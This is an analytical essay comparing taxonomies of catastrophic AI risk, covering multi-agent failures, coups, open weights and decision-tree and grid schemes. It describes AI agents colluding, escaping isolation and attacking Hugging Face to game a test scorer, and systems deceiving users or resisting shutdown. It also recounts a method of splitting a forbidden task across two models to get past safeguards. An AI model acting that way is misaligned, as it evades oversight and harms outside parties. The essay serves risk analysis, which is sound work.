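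This is a good reason to doubt any forecast of a smooth decline. It is less fair as a description of Kulveit and colleagues, who argue that people might not be able to notice and coordinate. They expect AI-run police and surveillance to make protest less effective, and they propose ways to strengthen human control. Jedlička shows that opposition is likely, but not whether it would succeed, especially if it came after governments had stopped needing their citizens. This matters for a taxonomy because a diffuse threat can acquire concentrated actors as it develops. A protest movement, or a government that wants to suppress one, can change the course of events even though no single actor started the process.

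### Harm from many AI systems

In gradual disempowerment, humans make many of the early decisions. Hammond and colleagues study harms that arise when AI systems deal with one another, and exclude any risk that a single system could pose in essentially the same way. They identify three types of failure according to what the agents want and whether people want them to cooperate:

- **Miscoordination:** agents with the same goal fail to work together, like the two drivers.
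- **Conflict:** agents with different goals fail to cooperate when cooperation would leave them better off. Examples range from wars to overfishing.
- **Collusion:** agents cooperate when they should be competing, as when pricing programs keep petrol expensive.

Hammond and colleagues expect miscoordination to become rarer as AI systems get better at communicating. But greater ability may make conflict and collusion worse, because an agent that serves its owner well can also be better at threatening or exploiting others. They therefore argue that alignment is not enough. Even capable agents that faithfully serve people with similar aims can together cause a disaster.

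They also identify seven conditions that make such failures more likely, including private information, competitive selection and a lack of trust. The one that matters most for this axis is *emergent agency*, in which a group has abilities or goals that none of its members has. One termite cannot build a mound, and it makes little sense to say it is trying to, but the colony builds one reliably. Hammond and colleagues suggest that a group of moderation bots on a social network might similarly shift users' political views, although none was built to do so. They admit that this is speculative and hard to test with current systems.

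If emergent agency is real, it makes some threats harder to place on this axis. The bots are a crowd with no leader, but to an outside observer they behave like a single actor with a political aim. The one-actor test can help, but the entry should specify what the tester treats as the actor, because switching off one bot would probably change very little, while switching off the whole group would end the problem.

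A harm can also involve several AI systems without being diffuse. Hammond and colleagues describe an experiment in which a user split a forbidden task between a capable model with strict safeguards (Claude 3 Opus) and a weaker one without them (Llama 2 70B). When asked to write code with security flaws, each model succeeded less than 3% of the time on its own, but together they succeeded 43% of the time. Both models are now old, but the method does not depend on them. This is concentrated misuse because one person divided up the work and could have stopped it.

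When harm is truly diffuse, it may be impossible to hold anyone responsible. Hammond and colleagues explain that legal liability often depends on whether someone failed to take reasonable care. If neither an agent's developer nor its user could have foreseen the harm, perhaps neither is liable. Even if the law made someone answerable for each agent, a court would have to divide the blame among those people.

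### Whether some AI has to seek power

In an online discussion of AI threat models, one participant raised a different objection, that the diffuse harm Christiano describes is existential only if some AI seeks power. Christiano worries that AI systems will pursue measurable targets, such as clicks or profits, at the expense of what people really want. The participant argued that people can correct such systems as long as they can still notice the problem and fix it. YouTube, for example, first had its recommendation system maximise clicks and later changed it to learn from users' feedback. The harm would become permanent only if something prevented such corrections, and the participant could find no plausible candidate except AI systems that resist them. Another participant agreed that power-seeking was the main way the problem would become permanent.

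If this is right, every existential threat at the diffuse end of the axis would be a version of misaligned AI that begins slowly.

Bales disputes this conclusion, and so do Kulveit and colleagues. Bales thinks that interacting harms could plausibly cause an existential catastrophe even if no AI agent has limitless ambitions. Kulveit and colleagues argue that people might be unable to correct the system because the companies and governments that benefit from it would defend it, and the public would no longer have the wages, votes or military service that once gave it leverage. In this account, humans and their institutions seek power, and the AI systems only need to follow instructions.

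The YouTube example fits the objection well because one company controlled the system, saw a reason to change it and could do so. No one is in that position in a whole economy. But Kulveit and colleagues have to show more than a loss of influence. According to *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, disempowerment is permanent only if people have no realistic means of recovering their influence. A state with automated police and no need for taxpayers might meet that condition, although dictatorships have often collapsed because members of the elite turned on each other. The objection does show that a diffuse threat needs a step that makes the damage permanent. An entry for gradual disempowerment in a list of existential threats should include that step.

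### When the first axis has no value

The source-of-threat axis classifies threats by whether humans or AI systems want the harm. In many diffuse threats nobody wants it, so the threat may have no place on that axis. Chin codes the gradual loss of control as unintentional and multi-agent, and records the responsible entity as "variable" instead of choosing humans or AI. If diffuse threats are likely to have no clear place on the source-of-threat axis, the two axes are not independent.

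The catalogue has the same problem. It puts the race between laboratories at the human end of the first axis. But the laboratories want to win the race, and presumably none of them wants the catastrophe, so under the catalogue's own rule the catastrophe has no human source. The catalogue also puts harm from many interacting AI systems at the AI end, although Hammond and colleagues show that such harm can arise when every agent faithfully serves its owner.

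The two axes are only partly dependent. Thousands of unconnected fraudsters may each use a chatbot to steal. Arresting one barely reduces the total, so the threat is diffuse, but it clearly has a human source. A company whose faulty update blacks out a power grid is a single actor, but it intended no harm. A threat has no position on the first axis when the harm is unintended. This happens at both ends of the second axis, but more often at the diffuse end.

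One solution is to leave the first value blank and explain why, since the middle of the axis is already used for threats with both sources. Another is to change the question from who wanted the harm to whose decisions produced it. The race would then have a human source. Gradual disempowerment would begin near the human end and move towards the AI end as managers and officials handed over their decisions. The disadvantage is that a terrorist would have the same value as an employer who replaces staff with AI, although only the terrorist intends harm.

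## Placing threats on the two axes and choosing responses

The table below places ten threats on the two axes. Its rows show whose decisions lead to the harm, rather than who wanted it, so that the table can include a race between developers. "Mixed" means that humans and AI systems both make decisions that matter. A group with a shared plan counts as one actor. A dagger (†) marks threats that can happen without any of the decision-makers wanting the result.

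| Source | One actor | A few actors | Diffuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Human** | **Terrorist attack:** one small group wants the deaths and uses AI to cause them. **Seizure of power:** a president or chief executive uses AI to take over a country. | **Race between developers†:** a handful of laboratories neglect safety because each fears the others. | **Mass fraud:** thousands of unconnected criminals each use a chatbot to steal. |
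| **Mixed** | **Fraud by agent:** a criminal asks for money and the AI chooses the methods. | **Automated war†:** rival commanders hand weapons to AI systems, which misread each other and escalate. | **Gradual disempowerment†:** people hand over one role after another, and AI systems then make more of the decisions. |
| **AI** | **Misaligned agent:** one system takes power for a goal that nobody gave it. | **Colluding AIs:** several companies' pricing programs learn to keep petrol expensive. | **Market crash†:** thousands of trading agents react to one another. |

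Small changes to a story can move it to another cell. The source is mixed if the petrol companies' managers chose those pricing programs because they hoped for collusion, and human if they ordered the collusion.

Some threats don't fit in a single cell. Bales worries about harms that interact. Each could have its own entry, but neither a table of positions nor a flat list can show how they make each other worse.

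The table also gives every cell the same space, regardless of how severe its threats are. Mass fraud would do far less damage than a war, and is included mainly because its cell would otherwise be empty.

### Whether the blind spots were real

According to the catalogue, the axes revealed races between laboratories, harm from many interacting AI systems, and the difference between small and large misusers.

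The axes help less with misusers. The terrorists and the president are in the same cell because both are human and each acts as a single agent. They differ in how much power they have to begin with, which neither axis measures. The writer probably noticed this because placing misuse on a chart meant asking who the misuser was. Making the chart was useful in that way, but someone who saw only the finished chart would miss the difference.

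Races and interacting AI systems have their own cells, but neither was new to the field. Hendrycks and colleagues had a group for the AI race in 2023, and Hammond and colleagues had covered failures among AI systems at length by 2025.

Samuel Martin's *Overview and Analysis of Transformative AI Misuse* presents an earlier scheme that sorts existential risks from human decisions about AI by their outcome. It places terrorists with cheap AI-designed weapons under "decay", dictators under "totalitarianism", and races under both "war" and "decay". Sorting by outcome separates the terrorist from the dictator because a society that collapses is plainly different from one that a regime controls forever.

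Martin started from a 2019 survey of researchers, who gave a median probability of 20% to scenarios outside the five that the survey named. Some of them described failures of automation between AIs. (They also rated their confidence in their own estimates at a median of 2 out of 7.)

So the gaps were in one person's catalogue, and an afternoon of reading would probably have filled them. The axes are still an easy way to search for missing threats, because an empty cell shows where a threat might be missing, which a list does not. Mass fraud was added to the table after a search of this kind.

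### Weak and powerful misusers

A president who wants to stay in power illegally has always needed many helpers. In August 1991, the leaders of a coup in Moscow gave up after elite troops refused to storm the parliament building. *AI-enabled coups* argues that advanced AI could remove this check and let one person or a very small group seize power, even in an established democracy.

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar describe three ways AI could enable a coup. A head of state could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems loyal only to them. The head of an AI project could build secret loyalties into systems that the army later deploys. Or a few insiders could have exclusive access to superhuman abilities in strategy, persuasion, hacking and weapons design, and use them to gain power until a coup is possible. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar therefore want AI developers to share their best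 systems with several institutions. They also want governments to buy AI for critical uses from several independent suppliers, so that a hidden loyalty in one supplier's drones would not give anyone control of the whole army.

How soon this applies depends on how much of an army's work AI can do. As long as a coup needs several thousand willing soldiers, their ability to refuse is still at least a partial check.

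Buck Shlegeris, who leads the AI safety group Redwood Research, argues that "misuse" has two meanings and that people should stop treating them as one. The argument appeared around November 2024 as a note on *Buck's Shortform*, a page of Shlegeris's brief posts, about a month after Ngo had made a similar point about terrorists and militaries. (One online bibliography dates the note to August 18, 2019, which is when Shlegeris opened the page.)

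In one kind of misuse, AI lets weak actors do great harm. Shlegeris's example is terrorists who use it to design a bioweapon they could not have made alone. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo tried seriously to produce such weapons and failed. This kind of misuse is a large problem only where attack is easier than defence, because otherwise the same AI would help potential victims protect themselves. In the other kind, AI gives people who are already powerful far more power over everyone else.

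A company can reduce the danger of terrorism by training its models to refuse dangerous requests, or by removing dangerous knowledge from their training data. Neither measure does much about a chief executive who controls the training. Shlegeris recommends addressing that danger with security against insiders and with transparency, so that more people know what is happening inside the company. He complains that many people who discuss misuse propose remedies for terrorism while implying that these address both dangers. The complaint fits OpenAI's two frameworks quite well, since both cover biological weapons but not concentration of power.

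A commenter, jbash, thought even the security measures missed the main problem, because the people to worry about will be "fully authorized to misuse" the models. Shlegeris agreed and added the point to the note. Fabien Roger, another AI safety researcher, doubted that refusals are useless here. He argued that if the ordinary model reliably refuses to help with a coup, a chief executive plotting one needs a special version that never refuses, and a company can make that version hard to get. But he conceded that refusals would do almost nothing to prevent more routine abuses, such as stepping up surveillance of dissidents.

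Roger's reply works for a company whose procedures bind its own chief executive, but less well for a government that lawfully orders a military model that rarely refuses requests.

### Open weights and restricted access

A model's weights are the numbers it learned in training, and anyone who has them can run the model. When a developer publishes the weights, people can use the model without permission, and the developer cannot undo the release. Under restricted access, the developer instead keeps the weights and decides who may use the model and for what.

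In July 2026, Microsoft, Nvidia, OpenAI, Meta and more than a hundred other companies signed an open letter supporting open weights. Scott Alexander's essay *Open Questions On Open Weights*, published the following month, presents the arguments on both sides. Users truly own an AI only if its weights are open, which could matter a great deal if most work and communication come to depend on AI. But a criminal can also download an open model and retrain it to hack, even if its creator trained it to refuse.

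The best policy changes with the cell. The entries below are judgements about which way each policy pushes, and no one has measured them.

| Threat | Open weights | Restricted access |
|---|---|---|
| Terrorist attack | Raise the risk, because users can remove the safeguards | Lowers it |
| Seizure of power | Lower the risk, because opponents also have strong AI | Raises it, because the plotters may have sole access |
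| Race between developers | Unclear: rivals catch up more easily, but a lead is worth less | Unclear: there may be fewer competitors, but a lead is worth more |
| Misaligned agent | Raise the risk, because nobody can recall the copies, though outsiders can study them | Lowers it if the developer notices the problem |
| Gradual disempowerment | Unclear: people can own their AI, but automation gets cheaper | Unclear: automation may slow, but people depend on a few companies |

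The terrorists and the president are in the same cell of the chart but call for opposite policies, so anyone who chooses a response from the two axes alone will choose the wrong policy for one of them.

*It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* calls this the tension between control and distribution. Barak favours distribution for cybersecurity, expecting AI to help defenders more than attackers in the long run. Hospitals and city halls often cannot afford security staff, and an AI agent could install their updates and watch their networks all day. Attackers may have the advantage at first, because they tend to adopt new tools sooner. Barak is less sure about biological weapons. Open models keep improving and access to information will not stay blocked for ever, so Barak sees refusals there as a way to gain time for better defences.

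Nobody knows how much a chatbot would help a terrorist. *Thoughts on governing catastrophic AI misuse risk* lists three sources of public evidence: fast progress on relevant technical tasks, cases where models beat experts, and randomised trials of how much AI helps people in more realistic settings. It concludes that none of them is decisive, but still argues for quick action because the possible harm is so large.

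Even a restriction that works may prevent more good use of an AI capability than bad. *Protecting Society from AI Misuse* (Anderljung and Hazell, 2023) calls this the "misuse-use tradeoff". A ban on virology questions, for example, would block thousands of students for each attacker. Anderljung and Hazell accept restrictions where the possible harm is high, other measures are not enough and the restriction can be narrow. They would also restrict some things outside AI that an attacker needs.

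The most extreme form of control would be for a few governments to monopolise advanced AI. *Would concentration of power be bad* describes a scenario in which the United States and China take over the whole supply chain and allow only systems that serve their joint goals. This would probably stop small groups from building catastrophic weapons, but it would leave everyone else at the mercy of two governments. The essay still presents this as the only reasonable option if attack is much easier than defence. The argument depends mostly on that condition, which fails in at least one important field if Barak is right about cybersecurity.

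### When a warning would come in time

Alexander is neutral on open weights and would wait before trying to restrict them. Alexander argues that governments rarely prepare for a disaster but react strongly after a small one, so campaigners should save their effort for threats that will give no such warning. A superintelligent AI planning a takeover would hide until it was ready, so preparation has to come first. Criminals who use open models to hack will cause visible damage long before they bring down the internet, and governments will act then.

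Alexander applies the same reasoning to bioterrorism, but less confidently. The median attack on Wikipedia's list of bioterrorist attacks by non-state groups killed no one. He expects AI to make such attacks twice as effective before it makes them a thousand times as effective, and he expects one small AI-assisted attack to make the government panic.

The weak point, which Alexander acknowledges, is that serious attempts are rare and AI improves quickly. Suppose that AI doubles the effectiveness of an attack every two months, and that serious attempts come two years apart. Effectiveness would double twelve times between attempts, so the second could be about 4,000 times as effective as the first. These numbers are invented to show that the warning depends on how often people try. Alexander answers that AI will also make attempts more frequent, and that hacking will alarm governments anyway.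 The second answer seems stronger.

Waiting is also safer if the best closed models are well ahead of open ones, because the closed models' developers can see what open models will soon be able to do. Alexander puts the lead at about six months and expects it to stay there. If it shrank to three months, governments would have half as long to prepare.

### Defences that serve several cells

Some measures help against several threats and do not force a choice between control and distribution. Barak's clearest example is biological defence. Companies that make DNA to order can screen the orders, and governments can invest in early detection, faster vaccines and better protective equipment. These measures would hinder both a terrorist group and a misaligned agent trying to obtain a pathogen. Much of this work would also help against natural epidemics, so the money would not be wasted if neither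 threat materialised.

Similarly, more secure software helps protect against different kinds of intruder. A hospital with up-to-date systems is harder to break into, whether the intruder is a criminal gang, a foreign army or an AI agent trying to get more computing power.

Shah and colleagues and Ngo both noted that monitoring covers misuse and misalignment. Monitoring can also deter attacks. Barak imagines a North Korean intelligence officer considering using an American model for an attack. The officer may as well try if the worst outcome is a refusal, but trying becomes dangerous if the request could expose the whole plan. This deterrent works mainly against threats in the human row, because an AI agent has no career or life to lose.

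Monitoring can also make a seizure of power easier, because a government that reads everyone's requests to find terrorists can find its opponents the same way. Martin calls this danger "mission creep", where surveillance that is necessary against rogue actors gradually extends to everyone else. Barak proposes letting only AI monitors see the data, under strict rules about what they may report and how long anyone may keep it. That would protect privacy as long as the people who write the rules can be trusted.

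None of these measures does much about a race between developers. A pause might, depending on its details. Barak warns that if companies cannot train new models but can still sell existing ones, they may compete even harder for customers before the pause ends. A pause could also protect today's leading developers from newcomers, as the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty favoured the states that had already tested a bomb. It would also need verification, perhaps through inspections intrusive enough to concentrate power in the inspectors. Barak still wants research on verification and thinks a verified pause should remain an option.

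Martin concludes that no single strategy is enough, and the table supports this. A government with little money could still reasonably start with biological defence and software security, because they help in several cells and do little harm.

### The attack on Hugging Face

The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face is a good test of the chart because outsiders have studied it closely. METR published an independent investigation on August 26, the same day OpenAI published its own findings.

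OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents on a cybersecurity test and meant them to work separately. A fault in the test made some agents' tasks impossible. About 1,200 agents found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of those agents went on to attack Hugging Face.

METR concluded that the agents attacked a real company mainly to find out how the test was scored, rather than to steal the answers. They could already produce correct answers, but they expected the scorer to also check how they had obtained them. As far as METR knows, OpenAI had not switched that check on.

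No human wanted the attack, so its source would be fairly clear if the table classified threats by intent. But the table classifies them by who made the decisions, which is less simple here. OpenAI chose the test, asked the agents to hack as part of it, and gave some of them tasks they couldn't complete. The agents chose to go after an outside company, and METR found that they recognised at the time that this went beyond what their tasks allowed. The attack could reasonably be placed in the AI row, because the agents took the decisive step themselves, or called mixed, because humans set up both the goal and the pressure to cheat.

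The AI row seems the better choice. If setting an agent a task were enough to make the source mixed, almost every threat from a misaligned agent would count as mixed, and the AI row would be nearly empty. Choosing the AI row does not excuse OpenAI, because a company can be careless about what its agents are able to do.

Choosing the column is harder. The investigation found 1,200 separate agents, but at first most people would have put the attack under "one actor" without much thought. The Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026) reports an earlier belief that one or two agents were responsible. In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, one of the investigators recalls expecting a single initial agent, or perhaps a test designed for several agents.

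One can still argue that the agents were one actor, because they had a common aim and organised themselves to pursue it. One agent acted as a coordinator and sent hundreds of assignments to others. The agents developed signals to tell each other to stop or wait, and some risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the group. OpenAI could also have stopped all the agents by shutting down the runs.

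Other findings from the same investigation support the label "diffuse". The agents came from several different models, and nobody had designed them as a team. The coordinator sent only about a tenth of the assignments even while it was active. METR found that nine of 30 randomly sampled agents had received work that could be traced to the coordinator, so most apparently had not. Removing any one of the 700 agents would probably have changed little.

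Both readers apply the one-actor test correctly, but one counts the whole group as the actor and the other counts each agent as a separate actor. "One actor" fits the attack better, because the agents had a single target and a shared purpose. "Diffuse" fits at least as well for the days before the attack, when agents were pursuing many separate ways to cheat.

Whether the attack is classified as one actor or hundreds affects the response. Someone who sees one actor will want a quick way to stop the whole group, and training that makes agents less willing to cheat. If they see hundreds, they will first want to close the channels between the agents, since each agent alone achieved less than they did together. OpenAI needed both responses, regardless of how the attack was classified.

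### How threats change cells

The same incident moved across the columns within days. On the evening of July 8, one agent with an impossible task started the main message board and asked for help. Someone classifying the incident at that point would have seen a single agent looking for a way to cheat. More than 50 others joined within a few hours, and by the afternoon of July 11, nearly all the agents active there were taking part in the attack. Activity had fallen sharply by the end of July 13, after many of the runs ended.

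Threats can also move between rows, as when the general's AI stopped taking orders two years after the coup. A defence against coups may therefore also prevent some AI takeovers, which is a reason to give it more weight than it would get based on its cell alone.

Slower changes can pass through much of the chart. Barak guesses that if AI turns out very badly, a combination of problems will be responsible. In Barak's example, many people lose their jobs and blame AI, fairly or not. Public anger slows the building of data centres, computing power becomes scarce, and companies reserve it for their richest customers. A terrorist group then uses AI in a serious but not catastrophic attack. The American government panics and bars all new models from general release, so only the laboratories and the security services can use the best ones.

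Rumours spread about what those hidden models can do, partly because a model has once or twice acted in the outside world without permission. China stops publishing its models and begins a secret programme of its own. Eventually one side believes it has a large but temporary lead and is tempted to strike first.

The job losses are diffuse, the terrorist attack has one human actor, and the secret programmes are a race between two states. Closing off the models was a reasonable response to the terrorists, but it also helped start the race. A planner who classified the whole story as terrorism would have counted the ban as a success and overlooked its part in starting the race.

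## Decision trees, larger grids and causal pathways

The two-axis table puts terrorists and a president who wants to stay in power in the same cell, although they call for opposite policies. It also has no single cell for Barak's story, in which a ban aimed at terrorists helps to start an arms race. The AI Safety Camp map of 2023 also has only two axes and has similar limits. Anyone who needs finer distinctions can ask a series of questions about each threat, add more axes, or trace how each threat unfolds step by step.

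A decision tree can guarantee every threat a place, but an early answer may cut off later questions that still matter. Adding axes to a grid separates more threats, though the cells soon outnumber the threats that anyone has studied. Tracing a causal pathway shows where someone could intervene, but only in scenarios that someone has already written down.

### Five questions and six types

In *TASRA*, Critch and Russell (2023) use a decision tree to sort harms that AI causes to whole societies. They built it around accountability, meaning whose actions led to the harm, whether those people were a unified group, and whether they acted deliberately. The tree has five yes-or-no questions about the people who created the AI, and the first "no" determines the type of harm.

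1. Is one unified group, such as a company, an army or a social movement, primarily accountable for creating the technology? If not, the harm is Type 1, *diffusion of responsibility*. The flash crash of 2010 is an example.
2. Did the creators expect a major impact on society? If not, it is Type 2, *bigger than expected*. For instance, a social media company generates hate speech to test its filters, and the collection leaks onto the internet.
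3. Did they expect a substantial risk to society? If not, it is Type 3, *worse than expected*. An email assistant might learn that users accept more of its suggestions when it makes them nervous about offending their friends.
4. Did they intend the AI to harm anyone? If not, it is Type 4, *wilful indifference*. A company's staff might warn that its product harms users, while the company keeps putting off changes because the product makes money.
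5. Were they mainly acting for a state? If not, it is Type 5, *criminal weaponization*. If they were, it is Type 6, *state weaponization*.

The types call for different remedies. To prevent impacts that are bigger than expected, Critch and Russell want AI systems to take account of how many copies of them are running. For example, a chatbot can harmlessly persuade one person to have lunch in Central Park, but a million copies giving the same advice would overcrowd the park. To counter wilful indifference, they recommend outside audits and AI systems that auditors can understand.

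The method comes from fault tree analysis, which safety engineers use to check that they have considered every way a system could fail. The root of a fault tree is the outcome to avoid, and each branch tests a condition, such as whether some part of the system is working. If the answers at every fork cover all the possibilities, the end points must cover them too. "Yes" and "no" always do, so nobody has to think of every threat in advance. (Engineers' fault trees can also show that two failures must coincide, as when a fire needs both a gas leak and a spark. The *TASRA* tree gives each harm a single route, so it can't show this.)

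A taxonomy can easily be exhaustive without being informative, though. Critch and Russell point out that one could sort risks by whether the day of the month is a prime number. They consider a taxonomy useful only if it reveals new risks or suggests helpful interventions. In the post announcing *TASRA*, Critch hoped to persuade people outside LessWrong that logically exhaustive arguments are a good way to identify risks.

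The *TASRA* tree is exhaustive partly because of Type 1. The other five types depend on what the creators expected or intended, and Critch and Russell describe Type 1 as a hedge for cases where no single creator exists. They make it more than a catch-all by proposing remedies specific to it, including regulating algorithms as governments regulate food and drugs, and creating an institution to monitor how AI systems interact across the world economy.

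### The Production Web

The longest story in *TASRA* also belongs to Type 1. It is a revised version of a story that Critch (2021) told two years earlier in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*.

Several companies sell AI assistants that advise managers, and the managers find that the assistants can do nearly all their work. Firms that keep human staff cannot match the prices of firms that automate, so almost every firm either automates or closes. For a while, life improves in nearly every country. Goods become cheaper, and some people who lose their jobs receive enough severance pay to retire.

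The automated firms prefer to trade with one another, because other automated firms negotiate faster. Eventually a group of them in materials, construction, utilities, freight and manufacturing can supply all its own needs, forming the "production web". Their software has learned to pursue some mix of profit, size, market share and status by imitating human business leaders. Even the firms' boards can't tell whether the firms are serving people or merely appeasing them.

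By the time people are certain that the firms' aims conflict with human survival, they already depend on the firms for basic needs. The firms keep using up farmland, drinking water and oxygen. At best, people shut the firms down and endure decades of hardship. At worst, they fight a war against the firms or die out before they can organise one.

*Threat Model Literature Review*, a 2022 survey by researchers at DeepMind, records the main objection. Commenters thought such a failure would no longer threaten human existence if each AI system reliably did what its own user wanted. The objection is strong against one step of the story, because boards with trustworthy AI could ask it what their firms were doing. It is weaker against the competition between firms, because a board that learned the truth and slowed down would still lose business to one that did not. Critch replied that both problems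 need solving, and that the central one is a failure to cooperate on alignment.

### Where a misaligned AI belongs

The five scenarios that earlier tested the grouping schemes also show what the tree does well and badly.

| Scenario | Type | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Bioweapon | 4 or 5 | The company that made the model saw a risk but wanted no harm, while the terrorists who used it did |
| Misaligned agent | Usually 3 or 4 | It depends on whether the developer expected the danger |
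| Unsafe release | 4 | The company knew the danger and wanted no harm |
| War | 6 | States built the systems to fight, though two enemies are hardly one unified group |
| Loss of work and influence | 1 | No single group created the systems |

The unsafe release, the hardest scenario for the grouping schemes to classify, is the easiest here because Type 4 describes the kind of company that Krueger thought "accident" and "misuse" both left out.

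The bioweapon case, which every grouping scheme classified in the same way, is harder to place in the decision tree. All the questions are about a system's creators, and the terrorists did not create the model. Applied strictly, the questions are about the company that did, which makes the case Type 4. Critch and Russell clearly want Type 5 to cover criminals who adapt other people's software, since their examples are a delivery drone converted to carry explosives and a therapy program altered to cause trauma. One could count a person who modifies a system as one of its creators, but terrorists who only ask a chatbot for advice have modified nothing. Adding a question about users would solve the problem but make the tree larger.

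A misaligned agent has no type of its own, again because the questions are about its makers. Critch and Russell discuss such systems under Type 3. A system that learns from user feedback might deceive its user into thinking it is more helpful than it is, create new problems so that the user relies on it more, or prevent the user from turning it off. The same behavior belongs in Type 3 if the developer expected none of it, in Type 4 if the developer expected a substantial risk and went ahead, and in Type 2 if the system was a research prototype that nobody expected to matter outside the laboratory.

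These distinctions are of little use to an engineer who has to stop the agent, since the agent may behave identically in all three cases. They are more useful to a court, which would want to know what the developer foresaw. Leading AI executives signed a public statement in 2023 that compared the risk of extinction from AI to pandemics and nuclear war, so they would find it hard to argue that they had expected no substantial risk. Most takeovers by their systems would therefore be Type 4. The name of that type, "wilful indifference", is unfair to a company that saw the risk, spent heavily on reducing it and failed, but the tree has no separate type for such a company.

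### Timing and cause

A grid records several properties for every threat, instead of sorting threats through a sequence of questions. Yampolskiy's *Taxonomy of Pathways to Dangerous AI* (2015) combines when a system becomes dangerous with the cause, which gives eight pathways. He believed this was the first attempt to classify such pathways systematically.

| | On purpose | By mistake | Environment | Independently |
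|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Before deployment** | A saboteur alters the code or supplies unsafe training data | The designers give the system the wrong goals | People obtain a complete AI from an unknown source, such as an alien signal | A self-improving system develops goals of its own |
| **After deployment** | A hacker reverses the goal of a medical system, which then tries to maximise cancer cases | The system misunderstands a spoken command | A cosmic ray flips one bit in the hardware | The system passes every test for years and then takes over |

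Slattery and colleagues started with this grid because it was simple, defined its categories well enough to use, and was the fifth most cited of the documents they had found. They later split its list of causes in two.

Recording timing is useful because different people can act at each stage. Before deployment, the developer controls the system and can test it. Afterwards, users and hackers can change what it does. Yampolskiy admits that a dangerous property may enter at both stages, and that the line between them is very blurry for a system that keeps rewriting itself. For such systems, he suggests separating the time before they reach advanced capabilities from the time after. He also concedes that most of the problems he describes would fit several cells, and puts each in the one where he thinks it is most likely to occur.

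The "environment" column shows a danger of grids, which is that authors are tempted to fill every cell. Yampolskiy's examples of an AI that arrives ready-made include an alien signal, the uploaded mind of an animal, and whatever might result from running junk DNA as a computer program. These would probably have been left out of a flat list. In the grid they take up as much room as flawed design goals, which he calls probably the most discussed source of future problems.

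Critch and Russell object that the grid is not exhaustive, because it assumes that a system's creators share one intention. The Production Web has many systems with different creators, so neither "on purpose" nor "by mistake" has a clear meaning there. Yampolskiy mentions that a group of AI systems may be dangerous even if each is safe alone. He puts this under "independently", after deployment, alongside addiction and self-delusion in a single machine, but someone who read only the grid would not find it.

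### AI power and agency

Turchin and Denkenberger's 2018 paper *Classification of Global Catastrophic Risks Connected with Artificial Intelligence* presents a much larger grid and gives a practical reason for each axis. The power axis indicates how long people have to prepare, because an AI system's power should grow over time. The agency axis indicates whom preventive measures should target, whether scientists, states, society as a whole or the AI itself.

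The power axis has eight levels. It begins with the narrow AI of 2018, which could do one kind of task well, and continues with "young" AI, which is slightly better than humans and has begun to improve itself. The last levels are "mature" AI that controls the Earth and then spreads through the galaxy. The agency axis has ten columns, including human error, terrorism, people who knowingly take risks for profit, several kinds of misaligned AI, and interactions among many agents. Another column covers disasters that happen because no AI was there to prevent them.

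That makes 80 cells, of which only about a third have an entry. Turchin and Denkenberger say that the classification helped them identify risks that people usually overlook. They emphasise four:

- **Viruses with narrow AI.** A computer virus that could find software flaws and write convincing emails might spread across many kinds of hardware. It might also extort money and pay people to improve it.
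- **Young AI.** A system that has just escaped would be weak and short of time. It might choose a crude method, such as provoking a nuclear war, to stop its owners and rival AI systems from catching it.
- **Conflict between benevolent AIs.** One system might care only about humans and another about all living things. People might do well under either, but not during a war between them.
- **Halting.** An AI that runs the world's infrastructure could stop because of a bug, or because it has reasoned its way to the conclusion that its goals are pointless. Everything it controls would stop too.

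Halting looks most like a discovery that came from the grid. Anyone who asks what "errors and bugs" would mean at each level of power will eventually ask what happens when a world-ruling machine crashes. The case is weaker for the others. Turchin and Denkenberger describe many AI risks as "orphaned", meaning that earlier writers mentioned them and the field then dropped them. A thorough literature search would have found those without a grid.

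They support the possibility of conflict between AIs with a calculation. Suppose about 100 teams are trying to build artificial general intelligence, and their dates of success are spread evenly over two years. Successes would then typically come about seven days apart. A new AI may need longer than that to improve itself and test the results, so several could be gaining power at once. Both the number of teams and the two-year spread are guesses. The argument would fail if the leading team were a year ahead of everyone else.

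A deeper problem with the power axis is that it assumes abilities arrive in a certain order. In the timeline, an AI first turns against its creators, then finds itself confined, and only then escapes and hides. But the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face in 2026 got around their isolation while still trying to score well on a test. Turchin and Denkenberger also expected skill at phishing and at finding software flaws to appear as a superhuman talent in otherwise limited systems, but general-purpose language models acquired both skills along with many others. The axis is supposed to show how much time remains, so it can mislead people if the order is wrong.

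The authors do not always follow their own rules when choosing entries. They define a catastrophe as human extinction or the end of civilisation and say that they will not discuss technological unemployment, yet one of the cells contains "AI-driven unemployment".

### Seven dimensions for six risks

Chin goes further and describes each risk by seven properties. Intent and entity have already come up in connection with the source-of-threat axis. The other five are:

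- **Competency:** whether the AI succeeds at something people do not want, or fails at something they do want.
- **Polarity:** whether the harm comes from a single agent or from several agents interacting.
- **Linearity:** whether causes follow one another in a simple chain, or feed back on each other, as when a small delay spreads through a tightly run supply chain.
- **Reach:** whether the harm stays mainly with those directly involved in the activity (internal) or spills over to outsiders (external).
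- **Order:** whether the harm is a direct effect of AI or a consequence of some earlier effect. Mass unemployment would be first-order, and the political collapse that followed it second-order.

This is how Chin codes six catastrophic risks. "Variable" means that the property is not specific to the risk.

| Risk | Intent | Competency | Entity | Polarity | Linearity | Reach | Order |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
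| CBRN | Intentional | Competent | Humans | Single | Linear | Internal | First |
| Cyber offence | Intentional | Competent | Variable | Single | Linear | Internal | First |
| Sudden loss of control | Variable | Competent | AI | Single | Linear | Internal | First |
| Gradual loss of control | Unintentional | Competent | Variable | Multiple | Non-linear | Internal | First |
| Environmental | Unintentional | Variable | Variable | Variable | Linear | External | First |
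| Geopolitical | Unintentional | Variable | Variable | Variable | Non-linear | External | Second |

Excluding "variable", entity has three possible values (humans, AI, or a combination) and the other six properties have two each. This gives 192 possible combinations (3 × 2⁶) for six risks.

Only CBRN has a definite value in every column, so the other five risks each cover several combinations. Cyber offence covers three, one for each kind of entity, while environmental and geopolitical risk cover twelve each. Allowing for overlaps, the six risks cover 31 of the 192 combinations, leaving 161 without an example. Empty cells were helpful prompts in a table of nine cells, but nobody is likely to think carefully about 161 of them, and many may describe things that could not happen.

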